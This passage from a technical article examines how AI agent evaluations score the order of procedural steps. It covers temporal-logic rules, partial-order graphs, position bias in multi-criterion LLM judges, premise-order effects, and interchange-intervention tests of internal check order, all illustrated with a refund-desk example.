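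Another difficulty is that GPT-5, the judge that applied the six criteria, was also one of the three agents under test. The manual analysis also revealed problems in the benchmark, including tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways of completing them. Comparing runs with a reference trace has the same problem, since one correct run can't show all the others.

### Precedence in temporal logic

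*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses formal rules instead of a judge. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every point from here on" and F means "at some point from here on", so G(search → F cite) requires the agent to eventually follow every search with a citation. A program applies the rules to a recorded trace, and the same trace always gets the same score.

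The simplest rule about precedence is Before(identity, date). It holds only if both checks happen and the first identity check comes before the first date check in the trace. At the refund desk, an agent following the manual would violate this rule whenever a customer fails the identity check, because the agent would refuse without checking the date.

A better rule for a procedure that stops early is (¬date) W identity, where W stands for "weak until". It forbids checking the date before checking identity, but it doesn't require either check. An agent that stops when a customer fails the identity check therefore follows the rule, while one that checks the date first still breaks it.

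The Before rule also compares only the first call of each kind. Suppose an agent verifies one customer and then, in the same session, opens a second customer's order before verifying that customer. The agent still satisfies the rule because the first identity check came before everything else. Another rule in the language can compare, for example, the second identity check with the second date check.

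Software can enforce precedence while the agent is working. If the agent tries to call the date tool before verifying identity, the software can block the call, because nothing the agent did later could repair the violation. It can't enforce the citation rule this way, because an agent that hasn't cited anything yet may still do so.

### Seven models and six layers of rules

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, which take 2 to 50 tool calls to complete correctly. The procedures involve loops, branches and lists. The tools do simple arithmetic and are called tool_a, tool_b and so on, so a model can't guess the right order from their names. For each task, a script carries out the procedure once, and the scoring rules come from that single reference trace.

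The rules fall into six layers. A run's compliance score is the weight of the rules it satisfied as a share of the total weight. The last column below gives the lowest and highest share of rules passed among the seven models when nothing enforced the rules.

| Layer | What the rules require | Weight of each rule | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | the right tool at each branch | 2 | 65–100% |
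| Arguments from the prompt | inputs that match the task | 1.5 | 74–100% |
| Global sequence | all the reference calls, in order | 4 | 11–69% |
| Pairwise order | one particular call before another | 3 | 14–81% |
| Call counts | each tool called the right number of times | 3 | 86–98% |
| Exact arguments | correct inputs, including computed values | 1 | 68–100% |

The global sequence was the weakest layer for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed it only 15% of the time, although it gave the right final answer in 94% of its runs. Qwen3-Next-80B passed it more often than any other model, at 69%, but gave the right final answer in only 43% of its runs.

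The result holds for runs without enforcement. When the software blocked calls that broke a rule, Gemma-4-31B did better on the global sequence than on exact arguments, and the weakest layer also changed for some other models.

The global sequence is one rule covering the whole run, while call counts are several small rules, so these figures don't necessarily show that agents are much worse at following an order than at choosing tools. If a model gets each of 20 neighbouring pairs of calls in the right order 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole sequence right in only 36% of its runs. A run that leaves out one reference call also fails, because it can't contain the full sequence.

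### Penalties for harmless swaps

Some swaps that the sequence rule penalises appear harmless. In one procedure, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends each even number to tool_b and each odd number to tool_c, and adds up the results with tool_d. If the list is 8 and 3, the reference trace calls tool_b on 8, which returns 11, and then tool_c on 3, which returns 10. The total is 21.

An agent that handles the 3 first also gets 21. The tools have no side effects, neither call uses the other's result, and the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. But the run doesn't contain the reference sequence, so it fails the global sequence rule. If both numbers had been even, the agent could have swapped them without failing, because the rule compares only the names of the tools.

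Elkoussy and Perez could reply that the swap departs from the written procedure, which goes through the list item by item. They set out to measure compliance, and they consider following the procedure part of being correct. But agents then get low scores for harmless swaps as well as for swaps that could spoil a result.

They trace many of the order failures to models taking shortcuts by skipping calls or making several in a single step. Skipping a call is a fault, but making independent calls together need not be, and Shanghooshabad's compiler does it on purpose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 15% on sequence but 94% on answers, which suggests that many of its departures came from making calls together, although a model can also get the right answer after skipping a tool and doing the arithmetic itself.

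The rules the paper prints for one example run are looser than its general description. They require only that tool_b comes before tool_d, which would let the agent process the list in any order. However, a model that often broke even these looser rules would probably not reach 94% accuracy, so the strict version fits the results better. Rescoring the same runs with only the necessary orders would show how many of the failures matter.

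The weights make order look somewhat more important than equal weights would, but order accounts for most of the lost points either way. If each layer is treated as a single rule, the two order layers account for 73% to 97% of the lost points, depending on the model. With equal weights, the range is 61% to 96%. The share falls most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 76% to 61%.

Double counting probably has a larger effect. Elkoussy and Perez report that pairwise order alone accounts for 55% to 77% of the lost weight. If each trace had only one pairwise rule, that share would be 23% to 37%, so a typical trace must have several. They also note that the same faults tend to break both order layers. An agent loses 7 points for a swap that breaks the global sequence rule and one pairwise rule. In a task like their worked example, where the rules' weights total 46.5, that is 15% of the score, even though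 the swap may be harmless.

Enforcing such rules can make an agent less accurate. In one setting, the software blocked each call that broke a rule and warned the model, which could still make the call by repeating it exactly. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, but accuracy fell for five of the seven, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which dropped from 94% to 71%. Average accuracy still rose by about two percentage points because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The global sequence rules triggered nearly half of the blocks and rules about arguments triggered most of the rest, so the losses can't all be due to order.

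### Scoring against a partial order

A partial order specifies which steps must come before others and leaves the order of the remaining pairs open. At the refund desk, the identity check and the date check must both come before the refund, but the agent can do either check first.

The number of permitted sequences depends on which checks must come before others. If one of five checks must come before another, 60 of the 120 orders remain. If each of the five must come before the next, only one order remains.

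To score a run, an evaluator confirms that every required step appears and that no arrow points backwards in the trace. This differs from the simpler ways of comparing a run with a reference trace. A strict match requires the same calls in the same order with nothing added. An in-order match allows extra calls in between, which is how the global sequence rule in *AgentLTL* works. An unordered match requires the same calls in any order. Suppose the reference is "identity, date, refund":

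| Run | Strict | In order | Unordered | Partial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| date, identity, refund | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| identity, refund, date | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| identity, identity, date, refund | fail | pass | fail | pass, if repeats are allowed |

Only the partial order distinguishes the first run from the second. An unordered match accepts an agent that pays out before checking the date, and the other two modes reject an agent that only swaps two independent checks. Developers who choose between strict and unordered matching have to tolerate one of these errors.

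A distance score doesn't solve the problem, because it can penalize swapping two checks more than skipping one. When Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model to follow procedures, a quarter of its reward depended on the number of edits needed to turn its trace into the reference. Leaving out a call adds 1 to the distance, and swapping two neighbouring calls to different tools adds 2. This part of the reward is e^(−distance), so an agent that skips the identity check gets 0.37 and one that runs both checks in the other order gets 0.14. The rest of the reward came from the compliance score and the final answer. The trained model's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from learning the order.

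### What model judges miss

*ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's run against a partial order. It starts with a graph of everything the manual requires, then removes the branches that don't apply to the customer's request. If the customer's internet connection is working, for example, the steps for an outage are removed and don't count as missing. The agent's run is turned into a second graph and compared with the first. Missing steps, extra steps and steps in the wrong order each lower a different score, so the scores show what kind of fault occurred.

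To test the method, they took 200 correct runs of ten procedures and introduced one fault at a time. The fault was a swap in 200 of the resulting cases. They also asked language models to find the faults by reading the runs directly.

| Evaluator | Swaps correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Models that see only the final answer, average of four | 0% |
| Models that also see the trace, average of four | 1.8% |
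| GPT-5.4 with the trace | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 with the trace or answer and the required graph | 7.5% |
| Graph matching, after GPT-5.4 extracts the steps from the run | 91.5% |
| Graph matching, after GPT-4o extracts the steps from the run | 100% |

This helps answer whether a judge that sees every step would notice a swap, which Mohammadi's tests left open. Given the trace, GPT-5.4 identified 14 of the 200 swaps in *ContractEval* and called the other 186 runs clean, but it identified all the wrong branches and 96.5% of the extra actions. When it was also given the required graph, it found only 15 swaps. It did far better at finding swaps when it only had to list the steps and a program compared their order.

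If GPT-5 detects swaps as poorly as GPT-5.4 did here, Cao and colleagues' τ-bench figures include few of the runs whose only fault was the order of the checks.

Singh and colleagues also matched a graph of the manual against a graph of the run, both audited by people, and identified every fault. This mainly confirms that the scoring works as intended, because the researchers knew what they had changed. When a model extracted the steps, the method wrongly flagged 12.5% of correct runs with GPT-5.4, 39.5% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and none with GPT-4o.

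Singh and colleagues did not test whether the method accepts harmless swaps, the case that would best justify a partial order. Scoring against the audited graphs caught every swap in the experiment, so each one must have reversed a required order. The procedures may also have offered few opportunities for a harmless swap. Eight of the ten graphs have exactly one fewer arrow than steps, as a plain chain does. A graph with many free branches can have the same number, so the counts alone don't show whether these graphs are chains. But if most of them are close to chains, scoring against them is nearly the same as requiring the written order.

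### Where the arrows come from

The partial order is correct only if its arrows are, and language models are not yet good at finding them in a manual. Singh and colleagues asked four models to build the full graph from a written procedure. The best model recovered 31% of the arrows and the worst 2%, so the researchers wrote and audited the graphs themselves. A second audit of two procedures found no disagreement that would change the required path, but nobody has independently audited all ten.

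For tool calls with accurate declarations, the read/write test supplies some of the arrows. The procedure's author has to add those that protect a guarded check, keep a stock check close to the sale, or stop an agent from revealing order details to a stranger.

Another approach is to infer the partial order from several correct traces, keeping an arrow between two steps only if they occur in the same order in every trace. This removes accidental orders, but only if the order of steps varies enough across traces. Suppose ten independent checks appear in random order in five traces. Each pair has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring in the same order all five times. There are 45 pairs, so the method would add about three false arrows on average. If every trace comes from an agent that always uses the same sequence, the method would treat that entire sequence as required.

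Inference from traces can also remove an arrow that matters. Suppose an agent checks an order's age before checking that the order exists, and the order does exist. Both checks pass and the run succeeds, so the trace seems to show that the checks can run in either sequence. But if the next customer mistypes the order number, the agent will be checking the age of an order that may not exist. Traces in which every check passes are the least useful for finding guards, and they may be the most common kind in a collection of successful runs.

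### The case for the written order

A company may still prefer to score its agents against the manual's exact sequence, because strict order includes every arrow and so catches every reordering. Unnecessary arrows cause false alarms, but somebody can investigate those, whereas a missing arrow lets an agent make a harmful swap without losing points.

This matters most when nobody remembers why the manual is in its present order. Some reasons, such as protecting other customers' data or giving a fraud team cases to study, may not appear in the manual or in the data that the tools read and write. An evaluator who draws a partial order without asking may leave out the arrows needed to reflect those reasons.

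Strict order also makes audits simpler. An auditor can compare the log with the numbered steps without deciding whether a swap was harmless. If a customer complains, the company can show that it treated her the same way as everyone else. With a partial order, the auditor has to examine the graph as well as the run. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on which runs the graph's designers consider equivalent.

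The disadvantage is that Mohammadi's exact-sequence rule raised many alarms without finding a swap, and people who see too many alarms may stop reading them. If the software blocks calls instead of only recording them, a false alarm can also stop an agent from finishing a correct run. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a procedure partway can do harm because some of its effects may already have happened.

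A company can record every departure from the written sequence but fail only the runs that reverse a known arrow. Whoever maintains the manual can then review the recorded swaps and mark each pair of steps as "And" or "Chain". Until a pair is marked, the agent should keep to the written order, at least for steps that release data or move money.

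## A language model judging several criteria: order effects without failure

A manual's author may mark two checks as "And" because neither uses the other's result, but the mark can be wrong when a language model judges both in one prompt. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything already in the prompt and the reply. Its judgment on the second check can therefore depend on the wording of the first check and the answer it gave.

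Suppose a shop has a model score each draft reply to a customer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and politeness, and sends the reply if both scores are at least 4. One draft gets 5 for accuracy and 4 for politeness when accuracy is scored first, but 4 for both when politeness is scored first. Both checks pass in either order and nobody has altered a result, but the recorded scores differ. If another draft passes when accuracy is scored first, but its accuracy score drops from 4 to 3 when politeness is scored first, the order also determines whether the shop sends the reply.

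This is a counterexample to the claim that order matters only under failure or intervention. Even if the claim assumes independent checks, these two look independent by the usual test, since both read the draft and each writes its own score. The test doesn't detect the conflict because every score also goes into the model's context, the text it is working from, and can affect the next judgement. Unlike the card hold, the first check changes nothing outside the model.

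### Sixty tests of position

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in six open-weight models. The models scored texts from two collections that already had human ratings. HANNA supplied 96 stories and six criteria, including coherence, empathy and surprise. SummEval supplied 400 summaries of news articles and four criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A single prompt listed all the criteria for a text, and the model replied with a score from 1 to 5 for each, without explanations.

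The researchers put each criterion in every position. For four criteria, A to D, they used ABCD and its rotations (BCDA, CDAB and DABC), then DCBA and its rotations. Each criterion appears in each position twice across these eight orders. The same method gives twelve orders for the six HANNA criteria.

They used an item-blocked Friedman test to find out whether a criterion's position affected its score. For each story, the test ranks the positions by the score the criterion got in each. If position makes no difference, the positions' average ranks across all the stories should be about equal. Because the test compares each story only with itself, differences in quality between stories can't distort the result.

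Of the 60 tests (six models on ten criteria), 58 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance alone. These were all 24 tests for SummEval and 34 of the 36 for HANNA.

In the table, a gap is the difference between a criterion's average scores in its best and worst positions. The first number is the mean gap over the criteria, and the number in brackets is the largest gap. The last two columns show the scores' correlation with human ratings, first when the model always used the same order and then when the researchers averaged over the balanced set of orders.

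| Model | Gap, HANNA | Gap, SummEval | Correlation, HANNA | Correlation, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 (0.39) | 0.23 (0.39) | 0.201 → 0.290 | 0.399 → 0.433 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 (0.54) | 0.30 (0.46) | 0.300 → 0.323 | 0.400 → 0.421 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 (0.77) | 0.53 (0.80) | 0.244 → 0.263 | 0.423 → 0.444 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 (0.43) | 0.39 (0.79) | 0.330 → 0.337 | 0.445 → 0.451 |
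| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 (0.68) | 0.21 (0.29) | 0.338 → 0.381 | 0.455 → 0.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 (0.44) | 0.43 (0.61) | 0.347 → 0.354 | 0.483 → 0.507 |

The typical gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions is about a third of a point. This is slightly exaggerated because the positions were chosen after seeing the scores, and some position would score highest by chance. The pattern differs from model to model. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

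Averaging over orders raised the correlation with human ratings in all twelve cases, but only six of the gains were statistically significant. Random orders did about as well as the balanced set. Even after averaging, the correlations were no higher than about 0.5, so removing the effect of position leaves most of the disagreement with human raters.

Rotation puts each criterion in every position equally often, but it doesn't balance which criteria come just before it. In the eight SummEval orders, B comes directly after A or C, never directly after D. So when a change of order shifts B's score, the cause could be B's position or the criteria just before it.

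### From a shifted score to a changed verdict

Position can have a statistically significant effect on scores but may still change few decisions. Suppose the shop's model scores 100 drafts for accuracy, with a pass mark of 4. When accuracy comes last instead of first, 30 drafts each lose a point, so the average falls by 0.3. This is close to the typical gap in the study. The table shows two ways this could happen.

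| Accuracy score | Drafts, accuracy first | Drafts, accuracy last: 4s become 3s | Drafts, accuracy last: 3s become 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Drafts that pass | 60 | 30 | 60 |

The same average shift flips 30 verdicts in one case and none in the other. Xu and colleagues report average shifts for the criteria but not how many scores crossed a threshold, so their results could fit either case. They also report that reordering the score options for a single criterion changed which of four candidate answers ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts, but that test did not reorder the criteria.

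Many individual answers can also change when the average barely shifts. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions of people standing in a line and asked whether one person was in front of another. They wrote each of 1,800 questions in two equivalent versions, with the statements in different orders and some of them reworded. GPT-5-mini got 70% right in the first version and 72% in the second. But it answered 278 questions correctly only in the first version and 314 only in the second, so the version affected whether it was right on about a third of the questions.

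In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) counted how often verdicts changed in an experiment closer to the shop's. Three models judged about 5,000 combinations of a text and a criterion, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all of a text's criteria in one call. The verdict differed for 24.3% of the combinations with GPT-5.6 Luna, 22.6% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 11.6% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

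Much of this was noise. The researchers sent a tenth of the joint requests a second time, which changed 13.8% of Luna's verdicts, 12.1% of DeepSeek's and 7.4% of Gemini's. On the same texts, switching between joint and separate calls changed more verdicts than repeating a joint call did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. Judging criteria together therefore changes some verdicts, but the experiment doesn't show how many would change if the criteria were judged together in a different order.

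### The order of the list and the order of the answers

The prompt in Xu and colleagues' study lists the criteria under the instruction to "evaluate in this order" and asks for one line per criterion. Moving a criterion up the list therefore makes both its description and its score appear earlier. A shift could come from the order of the descriptions or from the scores the model has already written, and the study can't separate the two.

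An experimenter could isolate the effect of answer order by keeping the list of criteria fixed and varying the order in which the model writes its scores. Software can set that order by starting each line with a criterion's name and leaving the model to fill in the number. The experimenter could isolate the effect of list order by shuffling the descriptions and asking for only one score, so that no earlier score can influence it. Reasoning should be off at first, because a model that reasons before answering may settle its scores in a different order while reasoning.

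An example in *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a model's judgement on one criterion can affect its judgement on another. OpenAI's o4-mini compared two descriptions of a man in a photograph. The user had asked for a single ten-year age bracket. The second description was less complete because it gave a range across two decades, but the first invented details about period clothing. When o4-mini judged each criterion in a separate call, it preferred the first description for completeness and the second for factual accuracy. When it judged the criteria together in one call, it counted the age range against the second description under both criteria and preferred the first for both.

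Xiong and colleagues tested four models on two types of task, using cases in which people preferred different responses under different criteria. In seven of the eight comparisons, the model was less likely to vary its preference between criteria when it judged them together, even though the joint prompt told it not to let one judgement influence another. The researchers attribute this to writing the answers in sequence, but a joint prompt also shows the model all the criteria at once, so their comparison doesn't isolate that cause either.

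Human raters also let one impression influence several judgements, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the effect in models and people who scored the same qualities in two sets of essays. In each set, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters. Replacing the model with a person would not by itself make the judgements on different criteria independent.

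### Premise order in reasoning

Research on premise order offers better evidence about the order of the list, because the model has only one question to answer. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models facts and "if-then" rules and asked them to prove a stated conclusion. One version listed the rules in the order the proof would use them. The other versions changed the order but not the content, so the same proof still worked.

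With twelve rules, GPT-4-turbo produced a valid proof for 96.5% of problems when the rules were listed in proof order, and for between 76% and 84.5% when they were listed in other orders. PaLM 2-L fell from 88% to as low as 57.5%. The models tended to use the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule didn't yet apply, they often invented a fact that made it apply.

The researchers also reordered the sentences in 220 school maths problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This may overstate the usual effect, because they searched for orders that made a model fail and could include them in the test.

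Later results are mixed. In Jiang and Zhai's experiments, reshuffling the statements without rewording them changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording all of them (from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy") lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. But the statements were in random order both before and after the reshuffle, so the comparison doesn't test whether newer models still do better when premises appear in the order the proof uses them.

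*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) compared the order in which a program had built each problem with a random order. The order significantly affected four models on every type of problem, although shuffling improved results on one type. Whether shuffling helps or hurts can also depend on the model. When *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) shuffled the arguments in a problem, GPT-4o's results improved and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's got worse.

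*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested 18 models that can read images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5, and compared reordering the input with repeating it in the same order. On sets of medical images, one model changed about 10% of its answers when the images were reordered and 3% when the order stayed the same. For another model, the figures were 14% and 10%. Reordering the descriptions of an agent's tools had no reliable effect when the request made clear which tool was needed.

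Order also matters less when the reasoning is already complete. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning and asked models for the answer. The shuffling did not change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a set of hard science questions.

A model can answer correctly in every order and still represent the order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined the internal states of 16 small models on problems with shuffled rules. The more accurate models tended to represent the different orders more distinctly. This is only a correlation, and it became inconclusive for the hardest problems once Tao accounted for model size.

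### Separate calls, averaging and code

The most direct remedy is to judge the draft on each criterion in a separate call, with only the draft and that criterion in the context. One score then can't influence another, whichever call runs first. Asking about the criteria one at a time in the same conversation isn't enough, because the earlier answers stay in the context.

Separate calls don't reliably make the verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared separate calls with joint calls 27 times, and in 16 of those comparisons accuracy was equivalent to within five percentage points. Only two differences survived their main correction for multiple testing. Both were on essays by language learners, and both favoured joint calls by about six points. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was about five to seven points more accurate with separate calls, while GPT-5 was about two points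 more accurate with joint calls. A shop might still prefer separate calls because they let it change the order without changing the scores.

Rao and Callison-Burch's separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests as joint calls, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Each separate call to Luna therefore cost about 37% as much as a joint call. If the shop stops at the first failed criterion and usually needs only one or two calls, separate calls would be cheaper than judging all the criteria at once.

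Averaging over orders keeps the joint prompt, but the balanced set for six criteria takes twelve joint calls, which at Luna's relative prices would cost about five times as much as six separate calls. A few random orders may be enough. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the score options for a single criterion, three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, but they don't report the equivalent figure for shuffling criteria.

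Averaging stops any criterion from always having a favourable position, but it doesn't prevent one judgement from influencing another within each call. If a draft that deserves a low accuracy score gets a higher one whenever the model also judges its politeness, the average will be too high. Xu and colleagues measured agreement with human ratings, so we also don't yet know whether averaging makes pass-or-fail verdicts more accurate.

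Some checks don't need a model's judgement. Code can count the days since a purchase and compare the result with 30, and no earlier answer can affect the calculation. In Jiang and Zhai's task, a short program can answer every question correctly, but GPT-4.1 got only 77.5% right in the original version when the line contained 1,024 people. The code still needs the right input, so if a model has to find the purchase date in a customer's email, it should do so in a separate call, because the rest of a longer prompt could affect which date it picks.

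## Testing for order inside a language model

If a language model writes down a score for each criterion, anyone can see which score came first. But a shop might give a model the refund manual and a customer's details and ask for a single word, "refund" or "refuse", which doesn't show what checks the model made or in what order. Researchers can still test for order by changing the model's internal state partway through and seeing whether the answer changes as it would if the model were following a particular procedure.

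### Four explanations for one answer

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model now mainly of historical interest. They gave it a price and two bounds and told it to say yes only if the price was between the bounds. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

They wrote four causal models that solve the task perfectly but compute different intermediate results. They couldn't distinguish these models by their answers alone, so they used interchange interventions, which replace an intermediate value in one run with the value it took in a run on another input.

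Suppose one run has bounds of $2 and $6 and a price of $7, so the answer is no. Another has bounds of $1 and $5 and a price of $3, so the answer is yes. If Alpaca checks separately whether the price is below the upper bound, copying that result from the second run into the first should change the answer to yes, because $7 is above the lower bound. But Alpaca might instead compare the price's distance from the midpoint of the bounds with half the gap between them. Copying the second run's midpoint, $3, into the first would then leave the answer at no, because $7 is $4 from that midpoint and half the gap is $2.

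The last column below shows interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which Alpaca's answer matched the causal model's. Each figure is the best result from all the places in the network that the researchers tried.

| Causal model | Intermediate result | Answer in the example after copying it | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | no | 0.90 |
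| Left and Right Boundary | that result, and whether the price is below the upper bound | yes, if the upper-bound result is copied | 0.86 |
| Mid-point Distance | the midpoint of the bounds | no | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | the pair of bounds | no | 0.72 |

Copying arbitrary parts of Alpaca's state gave scores of about 0.50 for the two boundary models and 0.60 for the other two. The boundary models therefore fit much better, and Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the bounds.

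### Finding the result to copy

To copy a result, the researchers need to know where the network stores it. It may not be in any single neuron, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network that computes "p and q". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, its two neurons have the values

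h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose p is false and q is true, so h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. If h₁ stored p, copying its value from a run where both inputs are true should change the answer to "true". The copied value is 0.60, so h₁ + h₂ is 1.54 and the answer stays "false". The test fails because each neuron mixes p with q. Rotating the point (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees gives new coordinates equal to p and q, and copying the first coordinate changes the answer to "true", as predicted.

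Alpaca's state at each layer and word position consists of 4,096 numbers, so the researchers need a computer to find the rotation. Their method, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search (Boundless DAS), works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a position in the prompt.
2. Rotate the 4,096 numbers there into new coordinates.
3. Assign a block of these coordinates to each variable in the causal model.
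4. Copy a block from one run into another, rotate back, and let Alpaca finish.
5. Compare its answer with the causal model's prediction, and adjust the rotation and the edges of the blocks to reduce the disagreement. Alpaca's own parameters don't change.

At first the blocks have soft edges, so coordinates near an edge take a mix of their values from the two runs. The edges sharpen during the search until the method copies each coordinate completely or not at all. An earlier version required researchers to try different block sizes. In successful searches, each variable needed only 5–10% of the state.

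Wu and colleagues also tested whether the result was specific to the prompts they used. They found a rotation for Left Boundary with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, then used it with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 with the original bounds and 0.95 with the new ones. For a Left and Right Boundary rotation, accuracy was still 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

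None of this shows which bound Alpaca checks first. Left and Right Boundary joins two results with "and", and neither result depends on the other, so listing the upper bound first gives the same causal model. Left Boundary's higher score doesn't show that the lower bound comes first either, because the researchers had no corresponding model with only the upper bound, and they note that aligning two variables at once is harder. They also looked for both results in the same layer, so the test could not show that one appeared in an earlier layer.

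### Adding order to the causal model

To represent order, we have to make the second check's result depend on the first's. For the refund procedure, we can do this by giving the second check a third possible value, "not run", which it takes when the first check fails.

Let i and d be the results that the identity and date checks would return for a customer, and let I and D be the results the system actually has. The two orders are then:

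- **Identity first:** I = i. D = d if I is "pass"; otherwise D is "not run".
- **Date first:** D = d. I = i if D is "pass"; otherwise I is "not run".

We also need a rule for the verdict. The system could read both results and issue a refund only if both are "pass", or it could read only the second, since the second check can pass only if the first did. The two rules always agree in ordinary runs, but they can disagree when someone changes a result.

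### Three interventions

When a tester changes the identity result to "fail" for a customer who passes both checks, the date result becomes "not run" in the identity-first model but stays at "pass" in the date-first model, because there the date check has already finished. Both models refuse and give identity as the reason, so the tester can detect the order only by finding out whether the date check ran.

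If a customer fails both checks and a tester sets the identity result to "pass", the identity-first model runs the date check, which fails, so its reason for refusing changes from identity to date. In the date-first model, the date check has already failed. If the verdict depends on both results, that model still refuses because of the date. Both models then give the same reason, and the order shows only in the reasons they gave before the intervention, which the tester could have compared without intervening. If the verdict depends only on the second result, the date-first model reads "pass" and issues a refund, while the identity-first model still refuses.

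Finally, a researcher can test a customer who fails the identity check but has a recent purchase, setting the date result to "pass". The date-first model already has that result, so nothing changes and it refuses. In the identity-first model, "pass" replaces "not run". That model then gives an unverified customer a refund if its verdict depends only on the second result, and refuses if its verdict depends on both.

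| Customer | Change | Results the verdict reads | Identity first | Date first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes both | identity set to "fail" | both, or second only | refuse (identity); date not run | refuse (identity); date passed |
| fails both | identity set to "pass" | both | refuse (date) | refuse (date) |
| fails both | identity set to "pass" | second only | refuse (date) | refund |
| fails identity only | date set to "pass" | both | refuse (identity) | refuse (identity) |
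| fails identity only | date set to "pass" | second only | refund | refuse (identity) |

If the verdict depends on both results, setting one of them to "pass" or "fail" cannot reveal the order of the checks from the verdict. Whichever check comes first, setting the identity result to x gives a refund when x and the date result d are both "pass", and setting the date result to y gives a refund when y and the identity result i are both "pass".

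The reason a system gives can also mislead a tester. Suppose a system always evaluates both checks and, if both fail, names identity because the manual lists it first. For the customer who fails both, it gives identity as the reason, then changes the reason to date when the tester sets identity to "pass". The identity-first model gives the same reasons, but in this system neither check depends on the other's result. To tell the two systems apart, the tester has to know whether the date is still evaluated after identity has failed.

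### Copying a result from another customer

The tester can learn more from the verdict by copying a check's result from one customer to another, as Wu and colleagues did between prices, because the copied result may be "not run".

Suppose Ana passes both checks, while Ben has a recent purchase but fails the identity check. If the system checks identity first, Ben's date result is "not run". If we copy that result into Ana's run, she no longer has a passed date check and the system refuses her refund. If the system checks the date first, or always runs both checks, Ben's date result is "pass", and Ana still gets her refund after we copy it.

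A second swap distinguishes the remaining two possibilities. Cara would pass the identity check, but her purchase is too old for a refund. If the system checks the date first, her identity result is "not run", and copying it into Ana's run makes the system refuse Ana's refund. Otherwise, Cara's identity result is "pass", and Ana still gets her refund after the copy.

| System | Ana gets Ben's date result | Ana gets Cara's identity result |
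|---|---|---|
| identity first | refuse | refund |
| date first | refund | refuse |
| evaluates both | refund | refund |

This works whether the verdict depends on both results or only the second. But it assumes that the system refuses when one result is "pass" and the other is "not run", a combination that never occurs in ordinary runs. A system that refuses only if a result is "fail" would give the correct verdict for every customer but would refund Ana after both swaps. A tester would then wrongly conclude that it evaluates both checks.

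Testing random pairs of customers would be inefficient. If the four combinations of pass and fail are equally common, the identity-first model and the model that evaluates both checks give different verdicts in only one of every eight swaps of the date result. The identity-first model could therefore score 0.875 across all the swaps even if the network evaluates both checks, which is slightly higher than the 0.86 that Left and Right Boundary scored on Alpaca. A tester should choose pairs like Ana and Ben deliberately and report their results separately.

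For Alpaca, the equivalent test would copy the upper-bound result from a run where the price was below the lower bound. The overall score of 0.86 doesn't show what would happen in those cases.

### Whether a single pass has an order

A language model produces each token with one forward pass through a series of layers. A standard model runs every layer on every input, so it can't save work by skipping the date check. Saying the date check was "not run" can only mean that the purchase date no longer affects the rest of the computation once the identity check has failed.

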